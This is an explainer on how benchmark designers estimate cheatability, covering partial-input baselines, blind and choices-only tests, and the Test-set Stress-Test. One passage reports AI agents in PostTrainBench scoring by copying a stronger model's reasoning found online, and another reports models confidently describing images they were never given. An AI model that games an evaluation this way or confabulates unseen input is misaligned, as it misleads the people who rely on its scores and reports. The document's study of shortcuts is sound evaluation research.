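# Estimating how easily a benchmark dataset can be solved by shortcuts

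## Benchmarks, shortcuts and the meaning of cheatability

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, used to measure what a model can do. A program compares the model's answers with the known ones and averages the results into a score. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to decide which training methods work. A model can often score well through shortcuts, without the skill the benchmark was designed to test, which makes the score unreliable for both purposes. The cheatability of a benchmark is how high a score a model can reach using shortcuts alone, and dataset designers have developed a range of methods for estimating it.

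### What a score stands for

Nobody can observe mathematical reasoning directly, so a benchmark has to measure something observable. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. The dataset contains only the task and the metric, so concluding from a score that a model can reason is an inference. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the phenomenon.

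Kearns (2026) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were synonymous with capabilities. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to.

Many benchmarks follow a practice that DARPA, the US defence research agency, adopted in the late 1980s. Designers randomly split their data into a training part and a test part. Developers train the model on the training part and report its accuracy on the test part. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, called the test distribution. A model that only memorized the training answers would have no stored answers for the test part.

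Large language models do not always follow this routine. They first train on huge amounts of general text (pretraining) and can then answer many benchmarks zero-shot, meaning without training on any examples from the benchmark. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as the benchmark's own training set.

Interpreting a score also requires a baseline. The chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing, is 25% with four options and 50% with two. If some answers are more common than others, a model can beat chance by always giving the most common one, so careful designers also report this frequency baseline.

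### Shortcuts and artifacts

Hans, a horse owned by a German mathematics teacher, is the classic case of reaching right answers the wrong way. In the early twentieth century he answered arithmetic questions in public by tapping a hoof, and in 1904 a commission of thirteen people found no trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the horse could see, and found that Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when the questioner was in view but only 2 of 35 when the questioner was out of sight. Questioners unknowingly tensed as the taps neared the correct number and relaxed when Hans reached it, which cued him to stop. Because counting and watching the questioner could both produce correct answers, Pfungst had to remove the cue to tell which one Hans was doing.

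Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped similar cases in machine learning under the name "shortcut learning". An image classifier recognised cows on grass but missed a cow on a beach, because it had learned to look for grass. A pneumonia detector worked well on X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on and much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

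They also isolated the mechanism in a toy example, training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. At least three rules solve this problem: judge by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or look at the position. All of these rules also work on test pictures made in the same way, so those pictures can't be used to tell which rule the network learned. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where position was no longer linked to category.

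A random split guards well against memorising but not against shortcuts, because any regularity in the training data also appears in the test data. Collecting more data does not reliably help either, since according to Geirhos and colleagues even very large real-world datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. A slightly different definition is more useful for benchmark designers: a shortcut is a way of getting the right answer without using the capability they want to measure. An artifact is a regularity left in the data by how it was collected, written or sampled, which a shortcut can rely on. In the toy example, the fixed corners are the artifact, and answering by position is the shortcut. Both terms depend on the designer's intention.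 Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", so a designer has to say what the benchmark should measure before anyone can call a particular route illegitimate.

### From "cheatable" to a number

The word "cheatable" goes back to *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019), which applies it to a dataset on which a partial-input baseline gets high accuracy. A partial-input baseline is a model that never sees some part of the input that should be necessary to answer the question. One of the paper's examples is SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. A model that reads only the hypothesis should do little better than guess among the three labels, yet it gets about 70% right.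 One reason is that the paid workers who write the sentences may fall back on particular words when they need a contradiction.

"Cheating" here means getting high test accuracy from patterns that do not generalize, and the term implies no intent. Proofreading will not find those patterns because, as Feng and colleagues point out, people judge examples one by one, and each example may look sound when the regularity exists only across the whole dataset. Designers therefore use a probe, which is a model they run or train to find shortcuts rather than to rank it against other models. A blind test gives the probe only the text of an image or video benchmark, and a choices-only test gives it the answer options without the question.

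Turning the adjective into a quantity takes some care. Let $z_i$ be the restricted information about question $i$ that should not suffice to answer it, such as the text without the picture, and let $y_i$ be the correct answer. Let $\mathcal{F}(A)$ be all the models of a stated class $\mathcal{F}$ that someone could produce with data access $A$. Cheatability is then the best average score among them:

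$$C(\mathcal{F}, A) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}(A)} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{score}\big(f(z_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The access $A$ may include other questions from the benchmark with their answers, but never the answer to the question under test, because a lookup table would then reach 100%. Since $C$ is a maximum, a wider class of models or more generous access can raise it but not lower it. Any probe is one member of the class, so its score estimates a lower bound on $C$.

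A benchmark therefore has no single cheatability, and published figures support this. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested models on several visual benchmarks with the visuals hidden. VSI-Bench has questions about counts, sizes and positions in videos of rooms, and MMMU has knowledge-heavy questions about images from many academic subjects. The table compares some of their results with the SNLI figures reported by Feng and colleagues, who quote the lower figure from earlier work.

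| Benchmark | Model | Examples it could learn from | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI without the premise | A simpler classifier | SNLI training part | 67.0 |
| SNLI without the premise | BERT | SNLI training part | 70.1 |
| VSI-Bench without the video | Qwen2-7B | None | 24.7 |
| VSI-Bench without the video | Qwen2-7B | Other questions in the test set | 42.7 |
| VSI-Bench without the video | LLaVA-Video-7B | None from the same templates | 25.9 |
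| VSI-Bench without the video | LLaVA-Video-7B | 10,000 new questions from the same templates | 44.7 |
| MMMU without the image | Qwen2-7B | None | 34.2 |
| MMMU without the image | Qwen2-7B | Other questions in the test set | 33.6 |
| MMMU without the image | GPT-4o | None | 52.3 |

On SNLI the stronger language model, BERT, adds three points. On VSI-Bench access to the test set matters far more than the choice of model. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question earns 34.0. A blind Qwen2-7B scores below that zero-shot, so a designer who ran only this test would have seen no reason to worry. After training on other questions from the same test set (with cross-validation, so that no copy of the model was tested on answers it had seen), the same model beats the baseline by almost nine points. MMMU shows the opposite pattern. Training adds nothing for Qwen2-7B, while the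 much larger GPT-4o gets over half the multiple-choice questions right without the pictures. The comparison between those two models is rough, because Brown and colleagues scored Qwen2-7B by the probability it gave to the correct option and GPT-4o by plain accuracy. Qwen2-7B's slight drop after training, from 34.2 to 33.6, does not contradict the formula, because one training run may not find the best model in its class.

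### Knowledge-based and statistical shortcuts

VSI-Bench and MMMU differ because they are open to different kinds of shortcut. A knowledge-based shortcut draws on what a model learned in pretraining. Brown and colleagues give the example "How tall is the refrigerator?", which a language model can answer without the video, from what it learned about household appliances. A statistical shortcut draws on regularities in the benchmark's own questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, another visual benchmark, some questions ask which object is closer. Books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 such questions that involve them, and a bookcase is correct in none of the 42 that involve one. A model learns these regularities from other questions in the benchmark, or from questions generated by the same program.

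Model size helps show whether a model that answers without visual input is relying on stored knowledge or learnable patterns. Brown and colleagues compared versions of one vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision, built on language models of three sizes. The blind score stayed flat on VSI-Bench but rose with size on MMMU, where using a larger language model improved the score more than adding the images did. We would expect these results if blind success comes mostly from stored knowledge on MMMU and mostly from learnable patterns on VSI-Bench.

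The line between them is not sharp, because a probe can also learn the usual height of a refrigerator from the answers to other refrigerator questions in the test set. They differ more in where a model gets the pattern than in the pattern itself. A shortcut can also work in the real world. Guessing the usual height would be about right in most kitchens, but it counts as a shortcut because the benchmark exists to measure what a model can see. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut in visual benchmarks as any pattern, whatever its origin, that makes the visual input redundant.

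### Neighbouring problems

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in the data that a tested model trained on. It inflates scores as shortcuts do, but it depends on what a given model has already seen. New questions written in the same way would fix contamination but not an artifact, because they would contain the artifact too. The two problems also turn up in different benchmarks. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) audited twelve multiple-choice benchmarks for both. In TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 47% of the questions were on the open web, but only 6% had a shortcut. In Social IQa, which asks about everyday social situations, almost none were online, but 23% had a shortcut. The criterion for a shortcut was strict, requiring language models to pick the right option without seeing the question and also fail to work out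 what the question had been.

Wrong labels tend to lower scores, because a model that has the skill loses points for correct answers. MMLU-Redux corrects the answer key of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. The ten models that Balepur and colleagues tested averaged 81% with the corrected key and 79% with the original. Poorly made wrong options have a similar effect. In one question from MMLU-Pro, a harder edition of MMLU, the keyed answer is that an atomic number changes by "zero", but "does not change" is listed as a wrong option, so knowing physics doesn't help a model choose between them.

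A cheatable benchmark is not necessarily an easy one. *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nineteen benchmarks, including ones for legal, causal and moral reasoning. Simple classifiers were trained to predict the answers from surface features of the text, mainly which words and word pairs occur in each question. They did far better than chance on some benchmarks and no better than chance on others, but the scores of large language models were spread in much the same way across both groups. An easy benchmark can also be hard to cheat on. Randomly drawn two-digit additions are trivial for any current model, but a probe given only one of the two numbers would get almost none of them right.

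Cheatability describes a benchmark and a class of possible models, so it can't establish whether a particular model takes the shortcut. A high figure means that a shortcut exists, and a model with the same score may have used it or may have the skill being tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for signs that language models were using shortcuts by comparing their performance on questions whose answers simple classifiers had predicted correctly with their performance on the rest. Some models did better on the predictable questions, but unevenly, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

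### Why designers want the estimate before release

A shortcut in a benchmark can matter even if today's models don't use it. The AI researcher Goel, writing as shash42 in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* (June 2026), argues that a benchmark measures the simplest way to raise its score. An unused shortcut is harmless only while nobody is trying hard to raise that score. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers keep whatever changes improve their results, and training does the same automatically, so both drift towards the easiest way to score well. A higher score may then reflect better use of the shortcut, and the error carries over into model rankings and conclusions about which methods work.

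VSI-Bench is one example. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on those 10,000 template questions, its score with the video rose 20.4 points, from 36.7 to 57.1. Its blind score, without the video, rose 18.8 points. The two gains could be on different questions, so they do not prove that the model ignored the video when it had one, but very little of the improvement is clear evidence of better vision.

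shash42 proposes a thought experiment for designers. Imagine training a model on many questions like your own until it scores 90%, and ask what it would still be unable to do. PostTrainBench shows the value of asking. In this benchmark an AI agent gets ten hours, one data-centre processor and access to the web, and has to fine-tune a small language model to do as well as possible on a given test. The aim is to track progress towards AI that improves itself. The most promising strategy, however, is to find the written-out reasoning of a stronger model online and train the small one to copy it, and the two leading agents at the time, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, did so in most runs. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy from.

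The same essay argues against the common habit of making launch scores as low as possible. Suppose a frontier model answers 70% of the candidate questions correctly, and the designer keeps only the 30% it got wrong, so the model scores 0% at launch. If success on each question were independent luck, another model of the same ability would score about 70% on the remaining questions. shash42 grants that this assumption is unrealistic, since some of the discarded questions were easier. But any element of luck makes later scores climb faster than ability does. A low launch score is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark will hold up under optimization pressure, meaning sustained effort by people and training procedures to raise the score.

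The essay recommends that designers apply that pressure themselves by training small models on the data and reading what they produce, or by asking a coding agent to look for exploits. shash42 admits that no one will find every flaw this way, but it helps a lot to find flaws before release. A designer who learns at that stage that half the answers are "2" can rebalance them, rewrite the questions, or accept the bias knowingly. After release, other people's published results depend on those questions, and a corrected version is in effect a different benchmark.

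## Hiding part of the input

Pfungst tested Hans by taking away the cue and leaving the arithmetic. With a partial-input baseline, the designer does the reverse, taking away evidence that the question depends on and leaving any cues in place. Feng and colleagues describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input the model will see.
2. Reduce every example in the training set and the test set to that part.
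3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Score it on the reduced test set.

The designer needs to train a new model on the reduced examples. If a model trained only on complete examples failed on the reduced test set, the cause could be either a lack of clues in the visible part or the model's inability to handle incomplete input. A model trained on reduced examples can learn whatever link exists between the visible part and the answer. The designer then compares its accuracy with the frequency baseline, also called the majority baseline.

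Some models can't run with an input missing. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) scrambled the hidden part instead of deleting it, which removed its information without changing the models' design. To hide a question, they paired each passage and its answer with a randomly chosen question. To hide a passage, they filled it with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them.

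### Deciding what should be indispensable

The definition of the task determines which part of the input to hide. SNLI tests natural language inference, the task of judging how a hypothesis follows from a premise. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) argue in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* that an interesting case should depend on both sentences. They cite an earlier definition under which a premise entails a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more likely to be true. "Paris is the capital of France" fails that test because it is true whatever the premise is.

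Designers can also check their intuition by hiding part of the input from people. VQA is a dataset of about 614,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about 205,000 photographs. *VQA* (2015) reports that people answered 40.8% of the questions correctly without seeing the photographs and 83.3% with them, so the photographs clearly add to what people can guess from knowing how the world usually looks.

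A model may be able to do well without the hidden part of the input even if the answers are balanced over the whole dataset. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that the answer to VQA questions beginning "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time, while for "Is the man standing" it is "no" 69% of the time. A dataset could mix such questions until "yes" and "no" were equally common, and a model that read only the question would still do well. The answer has to be uncertain given the visible part, so the designer wants a high conditional entropy $H(A \mid Q)$, where $A$ is the answer and $Q$ the question. A high $H(A)$ is not enough.

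### Natural language inference without the premise

SNLI's designers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one definitely not true. The three labels are therefore almost equally common, and always guessing the most common one gives an accuracy of 34.3%. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) hid the captions and trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that classifies text by its words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the test sentences correctly.

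They repeated the test on MultiNLI, a successor that draws its premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other genres. The classifier scored 53.9% on a test set from the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on one from different genres, against majority baselines of about 35%. Since the score hardly fell on unfamiliar genres, the classifier had probably learned mostly from how people write such sentences rather than from the topics.

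Poliak and colleagues ran the same experiment independently, with a neural network in place of fastText, and got 69.0% on SNLI. To find the clues, they calculated how often each word in a hypothesis goes with each label:

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

Here $w$ is a word and $l$ is a label. If a word carried no information about the label, each of the three labels would appear with it about a third of the time. In their count, "nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. "Tall" appeared with the neutral label 93% of the time, and "instrument" with entailment 90% of the time.

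These words appear because workers saved effort. Most of the photographs show people doing something, so a worker who needs a contradiction can write that the person is asleep. For an entailed sentence, a worker can safely replace "guitar" with "instrument", or an exact number with a phrase such as "at least". For a neutral one, a worker can add a detail that the caption neither supports nor rules out, such as a person's height or a reason for what they are doing. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions also contributed. The instructions gave the example "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral one. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment, and purpose clauses like "to catch a stick" are typical of neutral sentences.

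Even the words that best predict a label are fairly rare, so no single word reveals the labels of much of the dataset. Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) looked for phrases that predict the label, allowing gaps between the words. "In this picture" occurs with entailment 96.4% of the time. A classifier given only such patterns reached 64.4% on SNLI, less than three points below fastText in the same comparison.

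Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets in all. In the table, "written" means that people composed the hypotheses, "judged" means that people labelled pairs mostly assembled automatically, and "converted" means that a program made the pairs from a dataset for another task.

| Dataset | What the pairs are about | Origin | Size | Hypothesis only (%) | Majority baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
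| SNLI | Photo captions | Written | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | Mixed genres | Written | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Properties of participants in an event | Converted | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | School science | Judged | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Common-sense likelihood | Judged | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | Paraphrases | Converted | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| SICK | Systematically edited sentences | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
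| MPE | Four captions of one picture | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | An added or removed adjective | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | What a pronoun refers to | Converted | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

(The MultiNLI figures are for its development set, because the test labels were not public.)

The probe's largest gains over the majority baseline are on the two datasets that people wrote, but automatically constructed datasets contain artifacts too. In FN+, a program replaced a word in each sentence with a possible paraphrase, and a bad replacement often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". The probe could apparently use bad grammar as a sign that the sentence did not follow. In SPR, by contrast, it correctly judged that "Experts were sentient" was true and "The campaign was sentient" false, which takes only knowledge of what the words mean. Poliak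 and colleagues think that such background knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, though relying on it is against the spirit of the task. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish artifacts from background knowledge, so a designer also has to look at the examples the probe gets right.

The four datasets in the bottom rows, where the results look reassuring, are also the smallest. On at least three of them, the probe gave the majority label every time. That could mean there was no shortcut to find, or that a network trained from scratch needed more than a few thousand examples to find one.

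### Questions without the picture or the passage

*VQA: Visual Question Answering* introduced the VQA dataset with a question-only baseline. Always answering "yes" scored 29.7%, and giving the most common answer for each type of question scored 37.5%. The paper's best network scored 50.4% from the question alone and 57.8% when it also had the photograph, so the photograph added only about seven points.

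The network without the photograph also did better than the people without it, who had scored 40.8%. On yes/no questions, the network got 78.4%, while the people got 67.6%, slightly less than they would have got by always answering "yes" (70.8%). The people could use common sense but had never seen the dataset's answers, whereas the network had trained on those answers and could learn, for example, that "tennis" is correct for 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". The network could also exploit the way workers wrote the questions. The workers could see the photograph, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless it contains one. Goyal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" gives an accuracy of 87%.

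To make the photographs in the VQA dataset harder to ignore, a worker looked through 24 similar photographs for each question to find one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that reads only the question gives the same answer for both photographs, so it must get at least one wrong. The question-only score fell from 48.2% on the original data to 43.0% on the balanced data. The winner of the 2016 VQA competition, which used the photographs, lost only about one point after training on the larger balanced set. The question-only score stayed well above zero, partly because a model can still get one answer in each pair right and partly because workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions.

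In reading comprehension, a model answers a question about a passage. Kaushik and Lipton tested models with each one hidden on five datasets. On bAbI, a set of 20 small reasoning tasks generated from templates, a model that saw only the passage got more than half the answers right on 14 tasks. On one task, a question-only model scored 91%, against 93% for the same kind of model given the passage too. In the Children's Book Test, the model fills in a missing word after reading 20 sentences of a story. For missing verbs, one model did better without the story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). The full model could have scored at least as well by ignoring the story, so this result also shows a weakness in that model.

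When a model was given only the last of the 20 sentences, accuracy was about the same or better for names and prepositions and a few points lower for verbs, but it fell from 31.6% to 24.8% for common nouns. A task with a long input can therefore be easier than it looks, and designers can test for this by hiding all but a small part of the input.

Two of the datasets were much harder to solve with part of the input hidden. On CNN, a set of news articles with the names replaced by anonymous markers, the full model scored 77.8%, the passage-only model 38.3% and the question-only model 25.6%. On SQuAD, where the model has to mark the answer in a Wikipedia passage, a score that gives credit for partial overlap fell from 79.1 to 14.8 without the question and to 4.0 without the passage. The 4.0 is less informative than it looks, because a model that must pick a few words out of gibberish will almost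 always fail, even if it has a good idea of what kind of answer to expect.

Kaushik and Lipton recommend reporting such baselines for every new dataset and in papers on new models. They suspect that the publication process discourages this, since a dataset paper may be more likely to be accepted if it leaves out an unfavourable result.

### Prompting instead of training

Because large language models can answer zero-shot, many designers now skip the training step and just ask the model to answer with part of the prompt deleted. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) describes two such tests for PoVisLE, a Polish benchmark for models that read both images and text. One test removes the image and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, while the other removes the question but keeps the image and any answer options.

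Blind scores on established benchmarks are often high. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six image and video benchmarks. Without visual input, the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. The table gives results for three of the models on MicroVQA (microscope images), MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions) and MMMU-Pro (a harder edition of MMMU). The blind percentages come from the published counts of correct answers.

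| Benchmark | Chance (%) | GPT-5.1: blind / with images (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: blind / with images (%) | Gemini 3 Pro: blind / with images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 20 | 43.8 / 61.5 | 44.9 / 63.5 | 32.1 / 68.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20 | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro | 25 | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

The MMMU-Pro row is notable because its designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. But the "70–80%" figure overstates the problem, because it is the blind score divided by the normal score, without subtracting chance. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. If a model scored 70% with the scans, random guessing without them would average 50%, which is 71% of the model's normal score. Points above chance are a safer measure, by which the blind scores in the table are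 still high.

Gemini 3 Pro has the best scores with images and the worst without them, so a blind score depends partly on how a model reacts to a missing image, not only on its general ability. When Brown and colleagues ran GPT-4o blind, they had to count replies that chose no option, mostly refusals, as wrong. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models often describe the absent image in confident detail and then answer from that description. They also compared two prompts for GPT-5.1. The first left out the image without comment, and the second told the model that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks in the table, and in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects. Asadi and colleagues conclude that the common practice of asking for a guess may underestimate how much a model can do blind. Their explanation, that the model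 draws on hidden patterns only when it behaves as if it could see, remains a hypothesis.

At least one recent benchmark does better. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested six open models on its new benchmark with and without the images. Removing the images lowered accuracy by 34 to 61 points on the easiest version of the questions.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, showed twelve language models only the answer choices for 1,000 questions from each of ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 subjects). They told the models to use "any strategy necessary". All twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason step by step before answering improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 25 when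 the question was visible. Some of this success comes from inferring the question from the choices, which is not obviously cheating.

A designer can also combine the tests to classify individual questions. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, collect answers from a pool of models under conditions such as image only, text only and both. They estimate how much the full input adds over the image or the text alone, whichever is better. If it adds little, the question does not test whether a model can combine the two. One of their examples asks for the colour of a pavement. The picture contains the answer, but the question and options already favour "gray".

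### What prompting can and cannot find

Prompting only measures what a model already knows or can guess, so it can greatly underestimate what the model could learn from the dataset through training. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a choices-only test on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. Qwen3-4B, a small model, got 23% when prompted. After training on options with the correct one marked, it got 41% on questions it had not seen. From a few thousand examples, a model might learn that the right option in a given benchmark tends to be the longest, or the only one without a unit, which it could not know from general knowledge.

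A dataset filtered to make choices-only prompting less effective can still contain shortcuts that a trained probe finds. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, was known to be vulnerable to choices-only prompting, so other researchers selected a subset, GoldenSwag, on which such prompting works less well. Chandak and colleagues trained their probe on both, and its shortcut accuracy (the held-out score of a trained partial-input probe) was 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

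ReXVQA has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues removed the X-rays and trained a text-only model on the public training questions. The model had 3 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. On held-out questions, it outscored all the leading models they tested, which were given the X-rays, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A blind test of a model not trained on these questions could not have shown how well a model can score by learning the benchmark's patterns.

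Another weakness of prompting is that the model may succeed from memory. *From Small to Large* (2026) showed twelve current models the four options from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models recovered about 25% of the questions. They may have deduced some of these from the options, but a model that has seen a question in pretraining can also recall its answer. A high blind or choices-only score then reflects contamination as well as any flaw in how the question was written. Asadi and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a base model released a year before ReXVQA.

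Training a probe on the partial input can also miss shortcuts. The probe is usually small, because designers can seldom retrain the largest commercial models, and a small model lacks much of the knowledge that a large one could use. That is why Qwen2-7B gained nothing from training on MMMU, while GPT-4o, with no such training, answered over half the questions correctly without seeing the images.

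### Cost and access

A prompted test costs about as much as one ordinary evaluation run. It needs no training data or access to the model's internals, and it works even on a benchmark of a hundred questions. Providers of commercial models charge by use, though, and *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* left those models out of its no-image test partly for lack of budget. Sending unreleased questions to a commercial model also discloses them to its provider.

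Training a probe requires a model the designer can modify and enough questions with answers to learn from. If a benchmark has no training set, part of the test set has to be used for training. Chandak and colleagues trained on a random half and scored the other half. The Test-set Stress-Test, a cross-validation method from Brown and colleagues, rotates which part is held out so that every question gets a score. With a 7-billion-parameter model on one data-centre processor, this took 36 minutes for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions and 14 minutes for MMMU. Smaller models can be enough. Chandak and colleagues got similar results on MMLU and HellaSwag with DeBERTa, an older model with roughly 500 million parameters, but DeBERTa failed to learn anything on benchmarks with ten options.

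It therefore makes sense to prompt a strong model before training a probe. If the model does well without the hidden part, the designer already has questions to inspect. If it does badly, the designer still has to train a probe before concluding that the visible part reveals little about the answer.

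## Training a strong model on the test distribution

A trained probe can learn only the patterns in its training examples, so the estimate depends on where those examples come from. Ideally they come from the test distribution. A designer can use the benchmark's training split if it has one, produce new questions with the benchmark's generator, or train on the test set by cross-validation.

### Where the training examples come from

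A training split is the easiest source to use, because it is often large and the designer doesn't need the test answers. The hypothesis-only classifiers for SNLI were trained on SNLI's training split, and Asadi and colleagues trained their text-only chest X-ray model on 100,000 of ReXVQA's roughly 573,000 public training questions. That model beat the leading models and the radiologists on a private test set. Keeping the test questions secret didn't prevent this, because they had the same patterns as the public ones.

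A probe that trains on separate data can miss patterns that exist only in the test set. Brown and colleagues suggest that such patterns may come from the selection of a limited sample, the question templates, or people filtering the test questions by hand. One example may be the CV-Bench questions in which books are the closer object 60 times out of 64, since another sample of pictures might be less lopsided. Another, practical obstacle is that most benchmarks for models that combine images and text are released without a training split.

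If a program generates the questions, the designer can run it again on new material to produce as many examples as the probe needs. Outside developers who know the templates can do the same without using the test set, and few people would call that cheating, so training on fresh questions is a realistic test of what may happen after release. It detects regularities that come from the templates and the source material, but misses those that arise by chance in the test sample or from later edits by hand. For exam questions written by experts, the method works only if the designer can pay the same experts to write more.

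Cross-validation on the test set works for any benchmark with an answer key. It lets the probe learn quirks of that particular set as well as patterns from the process that produced it. The main limit is size, because a few hundred questions may be too few for a probe to learn much. The probe also trains on correct answers that a model under evaluation should never see, so Brown and colleagues treat the score as a stress test for designers and not as a measure of how well an ordinary model performs. They call the phrase "train on the test set" deliberately provocative, and recommend the practice only as an audit before release.

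### The Test-set Stress-Test step by step

The Test-set Stress-Test (TsT) applies cross-validation to visual benchmarks. The probe is Qwen2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters that cannot process images at all. Brown and colleagues fine-tune it with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, which keeps five rounds of training cheap. (They also offer a version with a random forest, a simpler model that is easier to inspect.) The procedure is:

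1. Remove the image or video from every question, and keep the question text and any answer options.
2. Give all the questions to the original model and record its zero-shot scores.
3. Shuffle the questions and split them into five folds of equal size.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on four of the folds, with their correct answers.
5. Score that copy on the fifth fold, whose answers it has not seen.
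6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with a new copy for each of the other folds, so that every question gets a held-out score.
7. Average the held-out scores over all the questions, then subtract the average zero-shot score.

A made-up benchmark illustrates the calculation. It has ten questions about photographs, each with four options. Six are about the number of chairs, and the answer is "two" for five of them and "four" for the other. Three are about the colour of a wall, with no pattern in the answers, and one is about the colour of a stop sign. Each question's score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option.

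| Fold | Questions (correct answer) | Zero-shot scores | Scores after training on the other four folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chairs (two); wall colour | 0.25; 0.25 | 0.70; 0.25 |
| 2 | Chairs (two); chairs (two) | 0.25; 0.25 | 0.70; 0.70 |
| 3 | Chairs (two); stop sign | 0.25; 0.90 | 0.70; 0.90 |
| 4 | Chairs (four); wall colour | 0.25; 0.25 | 0.10; 0.25 |
| 5 | Chairs (two); wall colour | 0.25; 0.25 | 0.70; 0.25 |

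Every copy learns that the number of chairs is usually two, and it gives "two" a probability of 0.70 and each other option 0.10. This helps on five questions and hurts on the one with four chairs. The average rises from 0.315 to 0.525, a gain of 21 points. (A real model would need far more than eight training questions to learn this.)

To write this generally, let $z_i$ be the text of question $i$ and $y_i$ its correct answer, as before. Let $f_0$ be the original model and $f_{-k(i)}$ the copy that trained on every fold except the one containing question $i$. The bias score of a question is its held-out score:

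$$s(x_i) = \text{score}\big(f_{-k(i)}(z_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The TsT score of the benchmark is the average over all $n$ questions:

$$\text{TsT} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i)$$

The gain compares it with the same model's zero-shot average:

$$\Delta_{\text{TsT}} = \text{TsT} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{score}\big(f_0(z_i),\, y_i\big)$$

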